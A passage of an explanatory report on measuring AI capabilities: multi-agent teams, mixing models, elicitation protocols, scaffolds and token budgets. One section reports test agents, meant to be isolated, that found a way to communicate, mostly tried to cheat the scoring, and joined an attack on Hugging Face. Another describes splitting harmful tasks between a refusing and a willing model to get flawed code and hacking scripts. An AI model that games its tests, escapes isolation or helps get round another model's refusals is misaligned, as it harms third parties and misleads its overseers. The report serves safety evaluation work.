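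Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same rate, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

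The "hard resource ceiling" that Kim and colleagues warned of beyond three or four agents applies when the team has to share a fixed budget. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI increased the budget along with the number of agents, and agents working on mathematics can explore many approaches separately and discard the failures.

The result shows that this team could reach the proof, but not that it needed 10,000 agents. *Avalon-M1* notes that nobody attempted the problem with a single agent. The staff also made important decisions about which problems to pursue and which ideas to share, and they switched to an improved version of the model partway through. A single system with the same combined resources might have needed less total work, as in Sunehag's example of two components comparing bits. An evaluator who tested one agent, or even 100, would have sampled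 only a tiny part of what a well-funded developer could bring to the task.

### Agents that formed their own team

Agents may also delegate when nobody has asked them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks.

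The agents divided the work much as a designed team would. One assigned hundreds of tasks, and its workers often delegated parts of them to others. The agents set up rules for sharing resources and avoiding duplicated effort, although these sometimes failed and led to conflict. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information. An agent working alone has little reason to do that, since it would be risking its only attempt.

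Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that its members could not have reached alone. They think that even an agent of similar ability with much more time would probably have failed. They base this judgement on the agents' records, because nobody ran a single agent with the same total computation for comparison. The agents were started separately but, as with the shared files described earlier, they did not stay separate. A safety case based on what each agent can do alone may therefore leave out the group, which was the most capable system in the test.

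## Combining systems with different skills and restrictions

Most of the teams so far have consisted of copies of one model. In a mixed team, one system may have a skill another lacks, or accept a request another refuses. Finding each system safe when tested separately therefore doesn't show that they are safe together.

### Why separate passes don't add up

Suppose two agents are given the loan question. One can write the equation but has no web access to find a solver, while the other can find and run a solver but can't turn the question into an equation. Neither can get the interest rate alone, but they can get it together if the first agent passes its equation to the second.

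Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that when a step has more than one requirement, two agents together may reach a forbidden goal that neither could reach alone. If every step had only one requirement, the pair could reach only what one or the other could already reach. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In 900 records of tasks that used several tools, 42.6% contained a step with more than one requirement. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such steps are common but does not measure how often they are dangerous.

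When systems are combined, a refusal works like a missing skill, because it stops one agent from doing a step but leaves that step available to others. Two systems can therefore pass the same safety test, one because it refuses a harmful task it could do and the other because it is willing to do the task but lacks the skill.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also proves that a group of agents isn't necessarily safe just because each member is. A monitor that read every agent's context could treat the group much like a single agent. But the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safeguards, in which case nobody can run that monitor.

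### A willing model and an able one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired a frontier model that usually refused harmful requests with a weaker, openly available model that usually accepted them but often did the work badly. The frontier model did only work that was harmless in itself, so nobody had to bypass its safeguards.

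They also tested each model alone, first on the whole task and then on all the parts of the divided task. The second test matters because splitting up a task might help even without a partner. The table gives success rates in percent, and for each model alone it uses the better of the two results.

| Task and models | Weaker model alone | Frontier model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw: Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
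| Code with a deliberate flaw: Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Code with a deliberate flaw: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings: Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

Having two chances can't explain the result in the first row, because someone who tried Llama and Opus separately would succeed at most 3.3% of the time. The result in the third row is less impressive, since a six-point gain on 300 tasks could be partly luck.

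The strongest Claude model was the best partner for four of the five weaker models. But the results also depended on the weaker model. For example, Llama 2 13B did not score above 4% with any partner.

GPT-4 graded the code and scripts, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Jones and colleagues also made only limited attempts to get past the frontier models' refusals, and they note that better attempts might have worked more often than pairing models. All these models are old. If an open model can now do one of these tasks alone, pairing it with another model adds little on that task but may help a lot on a harder one.

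They conclude that developers should keep testing a model after its release. Each new model creates new combinations, so an older model can become more dangerous without changing. Nobody can test every combination, so choosing which other models to test it with is an important part of designing a test.

Later work has found the same problem in other kinds of components. *CompoSkill* (2026) reports that saved skills that each pass a security scanner can still cause harm when an agent uses them together. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that a group's safety depends on how its models interact, not on their size or alignment. It shows that a group's output can change greatly with the order in which the models respond. But tests of cooperation suggest that the ability of the individual models also matters a great deal.

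### Half a map each

The pairs in the 2024 experiment hardly had to cooperate, because the researchers had decided in advance which model would do what. Agents that meet without such a plan have to divide the work themselves.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested this with 32 models and small mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move. Reaching the exit scored 1, and getting partway earned partial credit. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone with the full information. Some mistakes were very basic. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates as row then column, and the other read them as column then row.

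OpenAI's o3 did worse when paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini than with another o3. The mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 spoke first, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares, but when it spoke second, it partly copied GPT-4.1 mini's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised weaker models' scores, even when a weak model then took over from o3.

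A mixed pair usually scored no higher than its stronger model, but it could score lower than its weaker one. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better when paired with a copy of itself than with the other.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 32 kinds of puzzle, pairing GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, with three strong ones. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, two copies of nano scored 0.35, and one of each scored 0.73. Nano's pairings with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored below two copies of the strong model, but well above the midpoint between the strong and weak pairs' scores.

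Order had less effect here, and letting the stronger model start is not a reliable rule. The pair with GPT-5 scored 0.76 when nano went first and 0.71 when GPT-5 did, the reverse of the result with o3. Order made no difference with Sonnet.

Stronger models lost less of their solo success when they worked with a copy of themselves. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half, far more than the strongest. Telling the models to use only stated facts, ask their partner questions, combine both views and recheck the answer recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. A tester who pairs two agents without such instructions may underestimate what they can do.

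Both studies deliberately used puzzles that one model could solve if it had all the information, so a partner could supply the other half of the map but not a missing skill. This design works well for measuring the drawbacks of cooperation, but it can't show whether the benefits outweigh them when neither model could do the job alone.

### Experts who compromise

Mixed teams have more to gain when their members know different things. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and then vote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

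| | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Team told who is the expert on each question | 86.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| At least one member right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's most prominent result is that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, where "best member" means whichever model does best on each question, as in the last row. Compared with the best single model overall, the teams did about equally well on four benchmarks and much worse on MATH-500. When told which member was the expert, they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but a deployed team would rarely have this information.

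In separate ranking tasks, Pappu and colleagues found that agents often settled on a position between the expert's view and everyone else's, even when they knew who the expert was. One advantage of this compromise was that the team's result hardly suffered when one member tried to sabotage the ranking.

### What MoCo counted

Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) seem more optimistic about collaboration. In *MoCo*, they compared 26 ways of combining models and found that the combination scored higher than the best single model in its group in 61.0% of cases. Each case was one method applied to one of two groups of three small models, in one of six areas such as mathematics or coding. One group had three versions of a model trained on different data, and the other had general-purpose models from three developers.

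A tiny gain therefore counts as much as a large one in the 61.0% figure, which is not a share of problems solved. The figure also covers methods that involve no conversation. The best average in the first group came from one that produces a new model by searching for better network weights. It averaged 0.729, compared with 0.549 for the best single model. Another method, in which the models criticised one another's answers and then revised their own, did worse than the best single model in both groups. It averaged 0.415 against 0.549 in the first group and 0.475 against 0.582 in the second. A method that ranked the separate answers and merged the best ones averaged 0.694 in the second group.

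Feng and colleagues also report "collaborative emergence", in which a combination solves problems that none of its members could solve alone. Of the problems that all three models in the first group had failed, the combinations solved 18.5% on average.

Some of these successes may be luck. If three models each solve a problem 10% of the time, all three will fail on a single attempt 72.9% of the time, but if each tries again, there is a 27.1% chance that at least one succeeds. Giving the single models as many attempts as the combination would be a fairer test. The figure for general knowledge was 15.8%, but those questions are mostly multiple-choice, and a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Some of the methods also trained the models further, so new learning may explain part of the effect.

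Another of their tests is better evidence that differences between models help. They kept the team at eight members but drew those members from one, two, four and then eight different models. Scores rose with the number of different models, although adding different models can also mean adding better ones.

### Teams with a trained coordinator

The teams that discussed benchmark questions did better once they knew who the expert was, and a coordinator can learn to predict who that is. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides tasks among a pool of models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its stronger version, Fugu-Ultra, beat all three on seven of 11 benchmarks, tied for first on one and lost to at least one of them on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 73.7%, compared with 69.2% for the best of the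 three. On Humanity's Last Exam, the margin was only 0.2 points.

Sakana AI sells Fugu-Ultra, and most of the scores for the other models come from their developers, who may have tested them differently. Fugu-Ultra can also call several models for one task, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

*SciOrch* (2026) trained a small model to coordinate frontier models on scientific questions that involve images. The small model scored 27.5% by itself before this training and 56.7% as a coordinator. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of its helpers, scored 52.9% alone and 53.3% with repeated attempts or debate. Testing the small model alone would have missed about half of the score it could reach with helpers, although most of the skill came from the helpers. Choosing one model for each question at the outset scored more than ten points below the best single model.

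How much a coordinator can gain depends partly on how often the models fail on different questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three models on 615 questions. The best model scored 88.4%, and always picking the best of the three answers would have raised this to only 92.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, always picking the best answer would have raised the score from 29.0% to 47.5%. Other models seem to help most on questions that are hard for every model. These figures are upper limits for choosing between finished answers, and a team whose members build on each other's work could exceed them.

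### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, rather than in the single system people usually imagine. In this "patchwork AGI", the agents could together do any task people routinely do, though none could do so alone.

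In a small-scale example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The coordinator then writes the summary. On a larger scale, agents would find one another through shared protocols and buy whatever skills they lacked.

The argument is mainly economic. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialized systems, and somebody then has to connect them. General ability could emerge without anyone intending it, either gradually as the network grows or suddenly with a better coordinator. People might also fill gaps by doing narrow tasks for the agents, which Tomašev and colleagues count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals.

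They suggest looking for networks of agents that routinely solve problems no single member could solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Testing one company's model would not reveal either sign.

The results for trained coordinators support part of this hypothesis, since different models can achieve more together than the best of them does alone. But the gains were mostly a few points, and the systems already included very capable general models. No experiment here comes close to showing general ability emerging from narrow specialists. Models left to organise themselves often do no better than their best member, which makes the hypothesis harder to believe for systems without a coordinator, at least with the models tested.

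The financial report is also a weak example because a single agent with a browser and a command line could do all four jobs. Kim and colleagues found that teams did much better than single agents on financial analysis, but the team members had the same model and tools, so the benefit came from dividing the work rather than combining different skills.

### Whether one strong model would be enough

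A stronger model can make a team unnecessary if it can do alone what used to take several systems. Tomašev and colleagues based their case partly on the limits of 2025 models, such as their inability to finish most software tasks longer than about three hours. The leading models of late 2026 can finish much longer ones. Sakana AI says its combination of models performs about as well as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two stronger models that the combination doesn't include. If so, a team can give users the abilities of the next single model early, and they may no longer need the team once they can use that model.

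This argument applies to skills but not to restrictions. A more capable model may still refuse a request, and it doesn't automatically gain another company's data, a laboratory account or permission to make a payment, so an agent that has these remains useful to it. Someone who wants help with a harmful task also still has reason to look for a second model that will agree to the part the first one refuses. In the 2024 experiment, making the refusing model more capable usually made the pair more successful.

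## Drawing out capability with scaffolds and compute

Besides adding a second system, an evaluator can get more out of a model by rewriting its instructions, giving it different tools or letting it work for longer. Evaluators call this elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they measure and what better elicitation would have shown. A large gap makes a system look safer than it is.

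### What an evaluator can change

An evaluator preparing the loan agent for a test has six main things to adjust:

- The prompt can include a solved example, or tell the agent to check its equation before solving it.
- The action loop controls how the agent gets from one step to the next. It might run every command the model writes, or collect several suggestions and run only the best.
- The tools open some routes and close others. With a command line, the agent can write its own solver even if it has no web access.
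- Separate calls to the model can play different roles, such as a planner that divides up the task and a checker that reviews the answer.
- The agent can make repeated attempts. The evaluator then needs a rule for choosing an answer, or can count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds.
- The token budget limits how long an attempt can last. Long attempts also need a way to free up the context window, such as compaction, which replaces earlier steps with a summary.

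These choices affect one another. A checker uses tokens that the agent could have used for further steps, and a large budget doesn't help if the scaffold stops the agent after 20 actions.

In early guidelines, METR (2024) said the model should at least be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window. METR called these recommendations informed guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation that way.

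### ReAct and Triframe

METR now uses two scaffolds for most of its own measurements. The simpler one is ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. On the loan question, it might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the question, the list of tools and a record of everything so far.
2. The model reasons briefly and chooses one action, such as running a Python script that solves the equation.
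3. The scaffold runs the script and adds the output to the record. Suppose it is an error message about a misspelled variable.
4. The model reads the error and writes a corrected script. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of tokens.

Triframe adds advice and a comparison before each action:

1. An advisor, which is a separate call to the model, suggests a strategy. It might recommend testing any solver on a loan whose rate is already known.
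2. Several actors work in parallel, and each proposes a next action. One might write a script while another looks for an online calculator.
3. Several raters, also in parallel, compare the proposals.
4. The scaffold runs only the highest-rated action, adds the result to the record and goes back to the advisor.

If Triframe uses one advisor, three actors and two raters, it makes six model calls for every action, while ReAct makes one, so it gets fewer actions on a fixed budget. The extra calls aren't worthwhile if mistakes are easy to fix, because the agent could try an action and correct it afterwards. They may be worthwhile if the agent can't undo an action. In one of METR's tasks, for example, the agent can query a function only a limited number of times. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a scaffold without raters, repeatedly used up most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print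 the results. A rater that read the script before it ran might have caught the omission.

Neither scaffold is best for every model. In preliminary measurements by METR, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

### A protocol for elicitation experiments

An evaluator who tries many setups will find some that look good by luck. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 24 tasks with any of them. The best-scoring prompt will then score about 69% on average, although its true success rate is 50%. Reporting that score would overstate what the system can do, whereas the usual worry about elicitation is that tests understate it.

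In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* to make such experiments more reliable. It describes a checklist that AISI's research teams share. Researchers first choose a baseline for comparing new setups, decide what kind of analysis to do and run a small pilot study. They then work on the prompts and the scaffold, make sure the agent is using its tools properly, and look for gross failures unrelated to ability. METR, for example, found that its scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

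The checklist also tells researchers to prevent data leakage, which here means letting information about the final test tasks influence the setup. A later guide gives more detail and refers readers to AISI's protocol. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes that includes the UK, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

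- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, which the evaluator uses to try things out by hand and see how the model behaves
- a tuning set with 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts, settings and other choices
- an evaluation set with 20–30% of the tasks, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the setup is final

With 100 tasks, an evaluator might use four for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. The lucky prompt's score would then fall to about 50% on the 24 new tasks. But a score from 24 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a small benchmark has too few tasks for both thorough tuning and a precise result. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark doesn't need to use most of its tasks for tuning.

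Splitting tasks into a tuning set and a test set protects the result only if the sets are really different. If ten tasks are variations on one puzzle, an evaluator who tunes on nine of them has in effect seen the tenth. An agent's saved notes and tools can leak answers in the same way.

AISI also asks its researchers to report setups that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. These reports show readers how hard the team tried. If one evaluator tests three prompts and another tests 300 prompts and five scaffolds, both may report a score of 40%, but the second result is much better evidence that the system is near its limit.

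How much effort an evaluator should put into elicitation depends on which attackers they are worried about. AISI uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Someone working alone may only rewrite the prompt, while a well-funded group can build a team of agents.

### Measuring a better setup in training compute

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so it is hard to tell whether a browser helps one model more than a planner helps another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. An evaluator would calculate it in four steps:

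1. Measure how well a model trained with an amount of compute C does without the improvement.
2. Measure how well it does with the improvement.
3. Estimate how much training compute, C′, a model would need to do equally well without it.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, suppose a model solves 40% of a set of word problems alone and 55% with a calculator. If a similar model without a calculator would need five times as much training compute to reach 55%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

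Davidson, Denain and colleagues used published results to estimate how much extra training compute would match the gains from tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and extra training data. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Any extra training they needed typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. In one case, a small model proposed 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model, trained as a checker, picked one. The pair beat a model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, but running the pair took about 200 times as much compute per question, which offset part of the saving on training.

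These figures are rough. The researchers ran no experiments of their own, and for many techniques they could calculate only a lower bound. They say they don't have high confidence in the individual estimates. The gains were also measured on particular benchmarks, which each technique's inventors may have chosen because the technique did well on them. Toolformer, a model trained to use several tools, gained the equivalent of more than 20 times the training compute on factual and mathematical questions but nothing significant on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

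A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps. If every doubling of training compute adds one point to a score, a technique that adds five points has a gain of 32. If every doubling adds five points, the same technique has a gain of only 2.

Compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated when no amount of training could replace a tool. For example, a model can't synthesise a chemical without laboratory equipment, however well trained it is. Averages like these may therefore leave out the indirect routes that matter most.

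The estimates come from models released between about 2020 and 2023 and don't carry over directly to current ones. For example, asking a model to think step by step gave large gains at the time, but developers now train their leading models to do so anyway. Even in 2023, the researchers found that it helped some newer models less.

### A 28-point difference on GAIA

Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how much scaffolds still matter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps.

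Starace tested five models with three scaffolds. The first was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, a planner wrote the next steps, an actor carried them out and a rater decided whether the answer needed more work. In the third, a planner wrote a complete plan without using tools, and an executor then followed it. The table gives the percentage of the harder (Level 2) questions that each model answered correctly, excluding runs that a particular software fault cut short.

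| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the planner, actor and rater than with ReAct. It was about 21 points behind GPT-5.5 with ReAct, but six points ahead with the three roles. Someone comparing the two models could therefore find either one ahead, depending on the scaffolds used.

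However, the scaffolds didn't have the same tools. All three could run commands and Python code, but ReAct had a web browser that the agent had to operate page by page, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points therefore combine the effects of the scaffold and the tools. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because those scaffolds had identical tools. Opus's scores in those columns differ by only one point, but changing the scaffold still moved Gemini's score by 11 points and Haiku's by 26, in opposite directions. Haiku, the weakest model, may have written poor plans, and the executor had no planner to revise them.

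Missing runs also make the size of the gap uncertain. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and all the failures were with Anthropic's models. In 314 runs, the company's interface returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. On the harder questions, this affected 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the three roles and none with ReAct. If those runs count as wrong answers, Opus scores 69.8% instead of 83.7%, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 14, and Opus stays behind GPT-5.5.

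Neither way of counting the faulty runs is quite right. Counting them as wrong attributes an interface fault to the scaffold. Leaving them out probably makes the remaining questions easier. The fault appeared after compaction had removed earlier web links from the agent's context, which happens only in long runs, and long runs are probably more common on hard questions. The true difference between these two setups is probably between 14 and 28 points.

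Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Anthropic's models fitted this prediction on the easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and three for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. A very capable model may need little help with a question it can answer in a few steps, but a bad setup can still hold it back on one that takes many.

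### No clear gain from Claude Code or Codex

In February 2026, METR tested whether its own simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It compared Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for software development, each with one of its own scaffolds, using the same model in both. Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their scaffolds than METR has into its own, and Claude Code can also start subagents to search code or plan the next steps.

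The comparison used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Evaluators estimate it by fitting a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes half of all eight-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve each time the length doubles. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1, or an 80% success rate, at two hours. The model therefore has a 50% time horizon of eight hours and an 80% time horizon of two hours. Neither figure measures how long the model itself works, which may be much less.

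Neither of the commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, gave a significantly longer time horizon than the scaffold it was compared with. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in only 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been the better scaffold.

METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling its budget from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the preliminary estimate. A more likely explanation is that Claude Code and Codex are both designed to work with a person present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step and submitted it anyway.

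The test may have missed some of what the products can do. METR ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit it better, and thinks a few prompt changes could moderately improve both products' performance.

### Why both results can hold

METR compared scaffolds that already worked well on its tasks, while Starace included one that seems to have suited its tasks badly. Fixing a bad match between tools and task can add many points, but further refinements may then add little. The Opus 4.7 comparison, in which the scaffolds had equal tools, fits this explanation, but it can't rule out a benefit from planning because both scaffolds had a planner.

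The tasks also differ, since METR's results are mainly about software and similar technical work, where an agent can do most of what it needs with a command line. Mak and colleagues likewise found a command line far more useful than a library of saved tools. GAIA depends more on finding information on the web, so replacing a browser with a search tool could matter more there.

Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode to save money. A separate planner lets a model think before it acts, which the reasoning mode would normally do. The planners may therefore have helped more than they would in ordinary use.

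A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two scaffolds are equally good, and METR's tests could have missed a modest difference. The two studies suggest that an evaluator with a sound scaffold needn't build many more, but should try at least one that works quite differently and uses different tools. Starace points out that this takes few resources and shows whether a score depends heavily on the setup.

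### Token budgets and time horizons

For a long time, evaluators had little reason to give agents large token budgets. An agent that got stuck usually stayed stuck, so extra tokens added cost without improving the score. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

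AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on cybersecurity tasks. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have recorded these as tasks the models couldn't do.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points, so high scores are expensive to measure. If each doubling adds four points, going from 40% to 60% takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. Even so, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each, while an attacker may be interested in only one task. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents used about 2,600 times AISI's limit.

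*More compute, more capability*, a later AISI study, shows that larger token budgets lengthen time horizons. At 2.5 million tokens per task, the most capable models had an estimated 80% time horizon of roughly two hours on narrow cybersecurity tasks. At 50 million tokens, it was roughly 14 hours. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

A limit on tokens affects the horizon so strongly because it cuts off the longest tasks first. In the data from AISI and METR, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack from AISI that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, an evaluator would have learned very little about whether a model could complete it.

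The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With that difference, a time horizon that doubled every five months at the smaller budget would double about every three months at the larger one. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget every year to make results comparable would therefore underestimate both the newest models and the rate of progress.

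These time horizons are only for cybersecurity tasks, which suit long runs because an agent can test an exploit and immediately see whether it works. The human times are estimates, and some tasks needed far more or fewer tokens than the trend predicts.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the full results behind much of AISI's work. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same simple scaffold, which included compaction and let the models submit an answer many times. The table shows how much the average score rose when the models' budget went beyond the largest in common use.

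| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

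Tokens also matter in software engineering, despite the small gains there. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Evaluators already use large budgets for these benchmarks, so their published scores include most of the benefit. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely among models.

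On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within the benchmark's usual small token budget. A model that writes medical advice has no test to run and no error message to learn from, so once it has given its best answer, more tokens mostly give it more chances to change that answer. McFadyen and colleagues caution that another scaffold might still improve the models' performance, and that the grading method may also limit the scores.

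More thinking can even make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models on 60 competition maths problems, with budgets of up to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. The models were fairly small and reasoned without tools, so the result is weak evidence about current agents that can run code, but it does show that evaluators shouldn't assume the largest budget gives the best score.

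To decide whether a score has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at what the last doubling of the budget added. If y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, the rate of improvement at the largest budget tested, M, is:

(y(M) − y(M/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Whether a score has plateaued can be judged by the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens, with growth considered weak if it is below one. Suppose a model scores 59% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 10 million. Since log10(2) is about 0.301, the rate is 1 / 0.301, or 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so the model is still improving even though a one-point gain looks like a plateau. By this measure, all ten models that attempted AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds.

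A flat curve can also have more than one cause. On The Last Ones, both the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. In other cases, the scaffold may have stopped the agent or filled its context with useless material.

### One long run or several short ones

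An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them for one long run or for ten runs of a million each. A long run lets the agent build on its work and correct its mistakes, while a new run lets it abandon a bad start. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at the largest budget for each benchmark, and counted a task as solved if any of the runs solved it. Ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. The success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but by only three to six points on the other three.

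Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with one long run. Splitting also doesn't help if each run is too short. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget into ten runs helped only when the total exceeded about 23 million tokens.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens to find when starting again becomes better than continuing. It measured progress in Elo points, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If the best of several independent attempts is always the one that counts, each tenfold increase in budget adds exactly 400 points. This is because, when ten attempts are compared with one more, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the best is among the ten. Agents that built on their own work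 improved faster than this at first. They kept improving throughout, but beyond a certain budget they gained less than fresh attempts would have.

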